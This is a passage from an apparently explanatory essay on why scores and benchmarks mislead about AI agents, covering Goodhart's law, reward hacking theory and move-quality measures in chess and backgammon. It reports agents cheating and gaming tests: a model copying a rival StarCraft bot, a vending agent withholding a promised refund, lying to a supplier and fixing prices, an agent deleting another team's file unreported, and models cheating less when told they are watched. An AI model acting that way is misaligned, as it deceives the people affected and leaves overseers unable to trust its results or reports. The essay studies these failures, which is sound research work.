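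McPheeters let Astra continue rather than disqualifying it, but first restored its code to an earlier version so that the copy would not contaminate it. A few hours later he reported that Astra could now beat top-tier bots, and Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) named Pluto as the only one left to beat. Pluto was apparently too strong. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes McPheeters asking two days later whether Astra could avoid a 0–1000 record, and answering after two hours that it could not.

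He could repair the contest because he had noticed the copy and still had the earlier code. The results alone showed a struggling entry suddenly improving, which a successful change of strategy could also have caused. The repair may have been incomplete, because Astra's later bots could have benefited if it still had notes on Stardust's code or the code itself in its working memory.

The case for calling this cheating is stronger than in the chess test. The contest is meant to show how well models write bots, and submitting somebody else's bot defeats that purpose. But programmers reuse code all the time, so a contest needs to state how much they may reuse. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives every model the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard software libraries to build on. Kotzer and Europa Press both describe the Stardust episode as cheating, though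 neither quotes a rule against downloading other bots. There is also little reason to accept the description of Astra as "frustrated", because an agent that tries one way of winning after another would also turn to something new after a run of losses.

In version 0.2 of the benchmark, published on 15 October, the models have no internet access. Astra came first among nine models, but its bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. If Astra had downloaded Stardust and submitted a copy, its score would have hidden how far weaker the bots it could write in an hour were.

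### Harm that earns points

Astra won its chess games with help from outside the contest. An agent can also follow every rule and still behave in ways its developers would not accept elsewhere. The agent that used nuclear weapons on Toulouse in Civilization VI, for example, made a legal move. In games like this, a complete record of the actions would contain no violation, and the harm may raise the score.

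Pan, Chan and colleagues studied this conflict in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), which introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 human-written text adventures with more than half a million scenes in total. The player reads a scene, chooses an action from a list, and earns points for reaching goals in the story. The researchers had GPT-4 label the scenes for harmful conduct, such as deception, physical harm and attempts to gain power, after comparing its labels with those of human annotators.

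Each agent therefore received separate figures for points and for harm. The researchers expressed harm relative to a player who chooses at random:

harm = 100 × (agent's harmful acts) / (random player's harmful acts).

The researchers tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect points, and agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tried to make both types behave better by instructing the language models to act morally and giving the trained agent an "artificial conscience", a second model that lowered the value of any action it classified as harmful.

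Pan and colleagues found that the steered agents did less harm but usually scored fewer points. They concluded, however, that developers could build agents that did better on both measures.

Suppose one agent earns 100 points and commits 8 harmful acts, a second earns 60 points and commits 1, and a third earns 55 points and commits 5. The third agent is worse than the second on both counts, so there is no reason to choose it. Choosing between the first two requires a judgement about how many points to deduct for each harmful act, which the agents' scores don't determine. With a penalty of λ points per act, the totals are 100 − 8λ and 60 − λ, so the second agent comes out ahead when λ exceeds about 5.7.

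A low harm figure can reflect poor play as well as good behaviour, because an agent whose story ends early has fewer opportunities to do harm. Some stories also cast the player as a villain, so a ruthless choice might just be good role-play. The models are several generations old, so the design of MACHIAVELLI is more useful today than its results.

MoralSim, which Backmann and colleagues introduced in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), uses much simpler games, in which it is easy to calculate what a harmful choice is worth. One of them is the public goods game. Each of N players has an amount e and puts some of it, cᵢ, into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by m and split equally, so player i ends with

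e − cᵢ + (m/N)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

If four players start with 10 points each and m = 2, everyone ends with 20 points when all contribute everything. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 10 + (2/4) × 30 = 25, and the others get 15. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, whatever the others do.

MoralSim adds stories with moral stakes to this game and to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other. In these stories, the most profitable action might mean breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues found that language models did not consistently choose either the moral action or the profitable one. The models differed sharply, and the more capable ones did not generally behave better. The models' choices were strongly related to the type of game and to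 whether a player needed a certain payoff to survive.

A model's total payoff is therefore a poor guide to its conduct, since a model can score high by exploiting others or low by keeping its promises. The score is more informative when selfish play also hurts the player. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had language models share a resource that would run out if they took too much. Most models overused it, often exhausting it in a single step, and so lost their own future income. Even the best models sustained the resource in at most 54% of runs. Stronger models did better, which suggests that the failure was at least partly due to poor reasoning.

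### A vending machine run for profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, uses money as the score in Vending-Bench. A language model runs a vending machine for several simulated months, finding suppliers, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which the score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock. Vending-Bench 2, from late 2025, uses the bank balance after a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge the agent and customers who ask for refunds.

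Some of the strangest behaviour in the 2025 study came from agents that had lost track of their business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, and when its account was still charged the $2 daily fee, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The score reflected such failures reasonably well, because an agent earns nothing once it stops selling.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench with an average of about $8,018, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*. But it also promised a customer a refund and then chose not to send it, and it falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version where several models run competing machines, it persuaded rivals to fix prices and directed them to expensive suppliers.

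The final balance does not show any of this dishonesty. Andon Labs learned of it by reading what the agent wrote. One unpaid refund of $3.50 is less than 0.05% of $8,018, and a hundred would come to only about 4%. Most of the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro may have come from ordinary skill at buying and pricing.

The instructions matter here as they did in the chess test. They told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and one can argue that Opus 4.6 did as it was told. A shop owner who said this to a new manager would probably not mean that the manager should cheat customers, but the owner could rely on the manager knowing about the law and the shop's reputation. If a simulator attaches no later cost to a broken promise, the agent loses nothing by breaking it. In general, a lie that gains x and has a probability p of costing L increases the expected balance whenever

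x > pL.

Real businesses face lawsuits, bad reviews and suppliers who talk to one another. A benchmark that leaves these out sets pL close to zero, so agents that lie do better on it than they would in a real market.

### When deceit is good play

Deceit is not always a fault in a player. Poker is unplayable without it. Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100, so that the opponent must pay 100 to win 200. If a share b of such bets are bluffs, and the opponent beats only the bluffs, calling earns on average

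200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100.

This is zero when b = 1/3. If a player never bluffs, the opponent can fold every time, and the player's best hands win nothing extra. Bluffing a third of the time leaves the opponent with no profitable reply. Marking down a poker program for every misleading bet would therefore penalize sound strategy.

Broken promises in Diplomacy can be defended in the same way, because negotiations are private and the rules do not bind anyone to an agreement. But Meta said that it had trained its agent Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised England its protection. This was an ordinary and possibly good Diplomacy move, but it was also a failure in Meta's attempt to build an honest agent.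 A win rate would not have shown either.

Many of these cases differ in whether the people deceived had consented. Poker players know that others may bluff and can allow for it or decline to play, but a customer asking for a refund on a spoiled snack has not agreed to be deceived. It also matters whether the harm ends with the game. A Diplomacy player who loses a supply centre is no worse off the next day, whereas an agent that deceived customers about real refunds would be taking real money.

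By these standards, Vending-Bench is hard to classify, because its customers do not exist. Some of Opus 4.6's remarks suggested that it knew it was in a simulation. If so, it may have treated the customers as pieces in a game, and its conduct would be weaker evidence of how it would run a real shop. But an agent can mistake a real situation for a simulation, and if it is honest only with people it believes are real, it will then cheat real people.

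Researchers could test this by keeping the payoffs the same and changing only the situation. An agent could play one set of games in which everyone has agreed that lying is allowed, and another in which the other side relies on its word. An agent that was both good at bluffing and trustworthy would bluff in the first set and keep its promises in the second, even when keeping them lowered its score.

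## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap, in games and outside them

In a boat-racing game, few people would abandon the race to circle a lagoon, so the score is a fair guide to how well a human player races. An agent trained on the score tries far more ways of playing than people do and keeps whatever scores highest. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to settle on one of the rare ways to score well while racing badly.

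### Choosing the highest scorer

Suppose a developer has a large supply of AI players. Their true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, but the developer sees only

score = quality + error,

where the error is unrelated to quality and averages 0, with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow normal distributions, score and quality have a correlation of 10/√(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89. The developer compares some number of players and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average result, first with this error alone and then with a loophole added.

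| Players compared | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's score, with loophole | Winner's quality, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 68.0 | 63.3 |
| 100 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 126.6 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 150.0 | 20.0 |

Without the loophole, comparing more players always helps, but the winner's score exceeds its quality by a growing amount, from 3.4 points to 8.6. For a player with a given score,

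expected quality = 50 + (score − 50) × 10² / (10² + 5²),

so a player who scores 90 has an expected quality of 82. A fifth of any lead over the average is error, however large the lead.

Now suppose that one player in 1,000 has found a loophole that gives it a score of 150, although its quality is only 20. The correlation between score and quality falls only slightly, to 0.83, and a developer who examined 300 players would have a 74% chance of finding none that use the loophole. If the developer picks the highest scorer from 100 players, the loophole does little harm. With 1,000 players, the highest scorer is worse on average than a player picked at random, and with 10,000 it almost always uses the loophole.

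How badly selection fails therefore depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, the highest scores correlate negatively with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to errors that depend on the goal, as they do in the loophole example, where the players with the largest errors are also the worst. A developer cannot work out from either result how large the rarest errors are in a particular game, and ordinary players provide little evidence of their size.

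### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

In the regressional variant, choosing a high score also means choosing a high error. The winner of a large poker tournament is probably a good player and probably had good cards. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can correct for it, as in the step from 90 to 82 above. The correction prevents disappointment but may not improve the choice, because it leaves the players in the same order if their scores are all equally noisy.

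The extremal variant occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. In the workshop game, suppose there is no flood and each player finishes building before starting to sell. Players who build 0, 1 or 2 times score 5, 8 and 9 points respectively, so among them more workshops mean a better result. But players who build 3, 4 or 5 times score 8, 5 and 0. An agent rewarded for workshops would build on every turn and finish with six workshops and no points.

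In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Strong chess players often play their opening moves quickly because they have studied them. Rewarding an agent for moving quickly makes it faster but doesn't teach it the openings. Altering the points stored in a computer file is a more direct example.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. When a tournament organiser uses ratings to sort players into groups of equal strength, a strong player has a reason to lose some games on purpose, because a lower rating would let them enter a weaker group and win its prize.

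Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. The boat in the lagoon is mainly an extremal case, because hitting targets indicates good racing only among boats that are racing.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A developer might hope to find a simpler reward that leaves out some details but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a reward exists. Let J(π) be the expected total that a policy π earns under the true reward and J̃(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

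J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proved that, when an agent can choose from all policies, only two kinds of unhackable proxy exist. One ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. The other gives every policy the same value, so an agent cannot learn anything from it. (If the true reward values all policies equally, there is nothing to hack.) Potential-based reward shaping belongs to the first kind, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

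Other proxies fail because an agent can mix policies. Suppose a poor policy is worth 0 under both the true reward and the proxy, the best policy is worth 1 under both, and a middling policy is worth 0.5 under the true reward and 0.8 under the proxy. The proxy ranks these three policies correctly, but an agent could also choose at random before each game, playing the best policy with probability 0.65 and the poor one otherwise. This mixture is worth 0.65 on average under both rewards. Switching from it to the middling policy raises the proxy from 0.65 to 0.8 and lowers the true reward from 0.65 to 0.5.

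The only way to prevent this is to give the middling policy the same value on both scales. Doing that for every policy makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward. The argument assumes the agent can remember how the coin landed. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result, with a longer proof, for policies that depend only on the current position.

With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, though they can be fragile. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the proxy still scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), even though the kitchen is now worth more than the other two rooms combined (3 against 2.5).

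Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable even if no learning agent would ever make the harmful switch. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, so a robot that could solve it might earn more by cleaning dishes better instead, but nobody expects a dishwashing robot to face that choice. Almost every proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, but the theorem does not show how often this will happen.

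*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) therefore proposes a looser definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In the loophole example, a player picked at random has an average quality of about 50. Choosing the highest scorer of 100 players is not hacking by this definition, because the winner's quality averages 67.4, but choosing the highest scorer of 1,000 is, because the average falls to 41.7.

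### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the harm from a faulty reward changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of road traffic, epidemic response and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

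One of the sudden changes came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway, where the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the controlled car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while large networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose nine cars could travel at 30 metres per second if the tenth stayed on the ramp, but all ten would travel at 25 if it merged. Stopping the tenth car gives an average speed of 27, so it earns a higher reward than merging even though that car's passengers never arrive.

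Most of the proxies looked reasonable by the usual check, which is correlation with the true reward. Only the motorway proxy correlated negatively, and Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each with a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task, and random guessing gives 0.5.

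Greater capability did not always make hacking worse in these results, as four of the nine proxies caused no such decline. In one, the agent earned reward in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the researchers treated the game score as the aim. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment, which counts as a failure only if the patient's priority is cost.

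### The curve for over-optimised reward models

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then optimise against a smaller model and score the results with the gold model.

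They measured how far a policy π had moved from the original π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π₀(x)],

summed over possible answers x. It is 0 if the policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when they generated n answers and kept the one the small model rated highest, and

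R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

when they used reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method.

For choosing the best of n answers, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values picked for easy arithmetic, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to zero by d = 4. KL, which equals d², is ln n − (n − 1)/n for this method, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the return to zero corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with data up to n = 60,000.

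If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of the true score, the true score would keep rising with the proxy instead of following this curve. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under more optimisation.

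A larger language model did not over-optimise more, which seems to conflict with the motorway result. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from where they had started. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. The results may also differ because a larger network in Pan and colleagues' simulations could find a new strategy, while a larger language model mostly wrote better answers from the beginning.

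These experiments are now four years old, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the measure. They did not expect their own models to be able to do this, but tests on programming and computer-security tasks show that agents in 2026 can.

### Limiting how far an agent optimises

If the true reward rises and then falls, a developer can stop training near the peak, but this requires some measure of the true reward, because the proxy is still rising at that point. Human raters can provide one, at a cost. Stopping early also gives up any improvement that a better proxy would have allowed.

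Another approach is to limit how much more often an agent may do something than a reference policy does. If the reference policy uses a loophole with probability ε, the best of n attempts uses it with probability at most nε. In the table above, ε is one in 1,000, so the limit for 100 players is 10%, and the actual figure is 9.5%. This limit holds however high the loophole scores.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for "quantilizers" applies the same idea. The developer picks a player at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest scorer, which keeps the probability of picking one with the loophole below ε/q. In the example, a pick from the top 10% has an average quality of 65.3, and one from the top 1% has 68.7. The top 0.1% contains only players with the loophole. Larger values of q are safer but give up quality that a perfect measure would have found, and the developer has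 to choose q without knowing ε.

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. This limits the average distance from the reference policy but allows rare, extreme gains. Suppose the reference policy uses a loophole once in a million attempts, and each use earns a million points. Using it in 1% of attempts adds about 10,000 points to the average reward and only 0.08 to the KL divergence. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also block almost every ordinary improvement.

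In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but the gold score at that distance did not improve. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Their curve also suggests a benefit from gathering new human judgments during training. If a developer replaces the reward model k times at even intervals, the predicted gain is

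β d ln k,

assuming that each new model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. New judgments reduce the extremal errors but not the regressional ones.

Keeping an agent close to its starting point does not make the proxy safe. Skalse's summary of the theorem, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, notes that the result still holds for the set of policies near a given base policy. The restriction does limit how much harm switching to a worse policy can do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its feedback-based method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, so the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is a competent driver, but an untrained agent would set a low minimum.

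All the limits based on a reference policy are useful only if that policy rarely cheats. Suppose it cheats with probability ε, and the optimised policy's probability of cheating is bounded by 100ε. If ε is one in 1,000, the bound is 10%. If ε is one in three, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

### Cheating on tasks that a program can check

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues could still write that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. Developers have since trained language models heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as programming. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tests it on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers would pass every test without being able to sort.

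Government testers have found such behaviour in their own evaluations. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old records and found some agents that had obtained solutions to the tasks and others that had exploited the scoring. Human reviewers confirmed each case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on computer-security tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the permitted scope of the task. It used another language model to search the records and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

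Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. This instruction is open to the same objection as the wording of the chess tests, since an agent could take it to mean that only passing mattered.

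After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no shared work to look at, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

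A team of agents that shares its work effectively runs a larger search than a single agent. If each of ten agents independently has a 33% chance of cheating, there is a 98% chance that at least one will cheat, and the others can then copy it. Limits on training would not prevent this, because agents can pick up the cheat by reading the shared record.

### What a low cheating rate means

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published comparable figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists them by how often their agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared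 file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

The table combines figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
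| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The most capable models do not cheat the most here. Pan and colleagues changed the size of a network while keeping its reward the same, but these models come from developers who use different training methods and may have made different efforts to prevent cheating. The figures suggest that such efforts can outweigh the effect of greater capability. They do not show what would happen if a developer made a model more capable and changed nothing else.

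An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating occurs. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has an average cheating rate of 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference matters to someone whose work resembles the scenario in which the first model always cheats.

Another result, from November 2026, makes low figures harder to interpret. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating was 34%, but it fell to 7% when testers told the model that they were measuring its behaviour. Suppose these rates also describe how the model behaves when it works out for itself whether it is in a test. If it believes that someone is measuring its behaviour in a share a of runs, the observed rate is

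7a + 34(1 − a) = 34 − 27a per cent.

A tester would then measure a cheating rate of 7% if the model always recognised the test, and 20.5% if it recognised it half the time, although the model would cheat in 34% of runs in unobserved work.

Gray Swan's figures might therefore be too low for models that often recognise a test, and part of the gap between two models could come from how well each recognises one. Applying the fivefold difference to Fable's 4.1% would not correct the tracker, because the 34% and 7% come from a single environment and an explicit announcement is a stronger signal than the clues in a realistic task.

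The fall from 34% to 7% doesn't prove that Fable was hiding a wish to cheat, either. The announcement may have made clear that the testers cared how the model did the task, much as a definition of "your own ability" stopped GPT-6 Astra from using a chess engine. Testers could separate these explanations by telling the model that shortcuts are unacceptable but that nobody is recording its behaviour. If it still cheated in about a third of runs, then the measurement had restrained it.

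A high cheating rate is easier to interpret than a low one, because recognising the test did not stop the model from cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is good evidence that it cheats readily in situations like Gray Swan's. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it rarely cheats anywhere, or that it behaves well when it suspects a test.

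## Judging decisions instead of results

An evaluator who has a record of a game can score the moves instead of the result. This is easiest in games such as chess and backgammon, where strong programs can estimate how much worse each move was than the best available move.

### Loss per move in chess and backgammon

Chess engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, define the centipawn loss of a move m as

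loss(m) = Eval(s*) − Eval(s_m),

where s* is the position after the engine's preferred move and s_m is the position after the player's move. Averaging this over a player's moves gives the average loss per move. A lower figure is better, and 0 means that the engine never preferred another move.

The same loss matters more in a close game than in a won one. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, therefore uses a formula from the chess site Lichess to turn an evaluation of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

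win % = 50 + 50 × [2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) − 1].

Losing 100 centipawns lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 41% in a level position, but only from 97.5% to 96.5% when the player is 1,000 centipawns ahead.

Chess has no dice, so the two players' losses account for the result. White's evaluation falls by each of White's losses and rises by each of Black's:

final evaluation for White = starting evaluation + Black's total loss − White's total loss.

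If an engine evaluated every position consistently, the loser of a game that ended in checkmate would always have the larger total loss. Real engines revise their evaluations as they look further ahead, so this holds only approximately, but the losses rarely contradict the result within a single game. Their advantage over the result is that they provide an absolute standard, which makes it possible to compare the quality of play in different games, such as one between beginners and one between grandmasters.

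In backgammon, a good decision can lead to a bad result because of the dice. Programs evaluate a position by its equity, the average number of points a player can expect to win from it. GNU Backgammon's *Checker play statistics* defines a player's error rate as the total equity given up divided by the number of unforced moves. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) explains that players usually multiply the average error by 500 to get a performance rating, or PR. PR also leaves out trivial choices, and a lower PR is better.

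Suppose Ann and Bob play one game for one point, without the doubling cube that players can use to raise the stakes.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 40 | 40 |
| Total equity given up | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Average error | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| PR | 5 | 15 |
| Result | −1 | +1 |

If the starting position is even, Ann's result is

Bob's errors − Ann's errors + Ann's luck = 1.20 − 0.40 + luck = −1,

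so the dice cost her 1.8 points. Ann made the better decisions and lost. Subtracting the luck from her result, as AIVAT does in poker, would leave +0.8, but that figure still includes Bob's mistakes. Her PR counts only her own.

### How well these measures track playing strength

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse more than 6,000 tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings. They skipped the first eight moves and any position where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also scaled down losses in unbalanced positions, where people tend to make larger errors. The table shows some of their results for 2006–2009.

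| Players' rating | Average scaled loss per move, in pawns | Moves matching the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 | 56.3% |
| 2500 | 0.071 | 53.1% |
| 2300 | 0.088 | 50.3% |
| 2100 | 0.102 | 47.7% |
| 1900 | 0.125 | 45.0% |
| 1600 | 0.137 | 42.9% |

Across the twelve rating levels, average loss was out of order only once, between 1900 and 1800. These are group averages, so they do not show how accurately the measure can rate one person.

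Researchers can use an absolute standard to answer questions that game results cannot settle. Players rated 2500 in the late 1970s had an average loss of 0.068, close to the later figure of 0.071, and Regan and Haworth concluded that chess ratings had not become inflated. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015) report that the players in the 2013 World Blitz Championship, whose average rating was 2611, played below the level of a 2200-rated player in a slow game. The championship results could not have shown this, because all the players were short of time.

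Scoring moves also produces more data. A professional might play 50 games in a year but make about 1,500 important decisions in them (Regan, 2012). The practical gain can still be small. When Zhou and colleagues added centipawn loss to Elo ratings and tested the result on players whose strength was changing, the new ratings reached each level only 0.28 games earlier on average. The researchers identified those changes from the Elo ratings themselves, so their test could not show whether move quality measures strength better than Elo.

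Madsen estimates that a backgammon player's PR in a single 17-point match, with about 230 decisions, has a 95% margin of error of ±2.5. A player whose true PR is 5 could easily finish one match at 3 and the next at 7. Over two tournaments of eight matches each, Madsen's own PR rose from 4.4 to 6.4, a difference of 2 ± 1.5. The increase is some evidence of worse play, though harder positions may also have contributed.

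### Easy positions and particular opponents

A low average loss can mean that a player faced easy decisions. When Guid and Bratko compared the world chess champions in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss, but they caution that he tended to play simple positions. Haworth and colleagues cite a 1965 game in which two players shuffled through a dead-drawn ending and matched a modern engine on 85% and 82% of their moves.

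The average can also improve when a player is losing badly. *Ailed* (2026), a study of a chess program with simulated moods, notes that losses shrink towards zero as the evaluation approaches its minimum, because the evaluation has little room left to fall.

The stakes also affect the size of an error. Backgammon Galore's *Normalizing Errors* describes a move that slightly raises the risk of losing a gammon, a defeat that counts double. The mistake loses less than 0.002 points of equity when the opponent needs three more points to win the match, but 0.049 when the opponent needs two, because a gammon would then end the match.

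Regan's method for detecting cheating, which the International Chess Federation uses, corrects for easy positions. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), it estimates the probability rᵢ that a player of a given strength would choose the engine's favourite move in position i. It then compares the actual number of matches, M, with the expected number:

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

Suppose a player matches the engine on 75 of 100 moves. If each match had a probability of 55%, z is about 4, roughly the threshold for flagging the player. If the positions were so easy that each match had a probability of 75%, z is 0.

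Correcting for the opponent is harder. In some positions, one move leads to a certain draw, while another loses to a single difficult reply and wins against anything else. An engine marks the second move as a serious mistake because it evaluates moves against the best reply. If the opponent misses that reply with probability m, the risky move is worth m on average and the draw is worth ½, so the risky move is better whenever m is greater than ½. Average loss still penalises a player who chooses it after correctly judging that this opponent will probably miss the reply.

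Even positions that engines rate as equal can be harder for one side to play. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 chess openings that Stockfish rated within 10 centipawns of level, using 16.1 million occurrences in online games. Results typically differed by about two percentage points from the score expected from the players' ratings. The same positions tended to favour the same side in separate groups of players, and the disadvantaged side spent longer thinking. Players who choose an opening may know it better, so the position itself may not cause the whole difference. Still, a player who steers towards positions that favour their side gains a small advantage that average loss does not measure.

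### Whether the judge must be the stronger player

When Guid and Bratko first compared the champions in 2006, they used Crafty, an engine rated about 2620, and faced the objection that an engine should play better than the people it judges. They repeated the analysis with three stronger engines and at different search depths. Capablanca still came out ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz.

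A weak engine can rank players correctly if its mistakes add about the same amount to each player's average loss. The averages change with the engine and its search depth, so Haworth and colleagues conclude that Crafty can rank the champions accurately, though its ratings of them may be inaccurate. Rankings are also less reliable when players are close, as when Crafty placed Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov and Rybka 3 reversed the order. Haworth and colleagues also warn that engines tend to make the same mistakes, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems.

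A judge is least reliable when it shares the player's blind spot. KataGo would have rated its own moves highly while it was losing to the ring attack. Most frontier language models picked the wrong position in Freeciv's scoreboard traps, so as judges they might approve of a player who made the same error.

### Checking a model's reasoning

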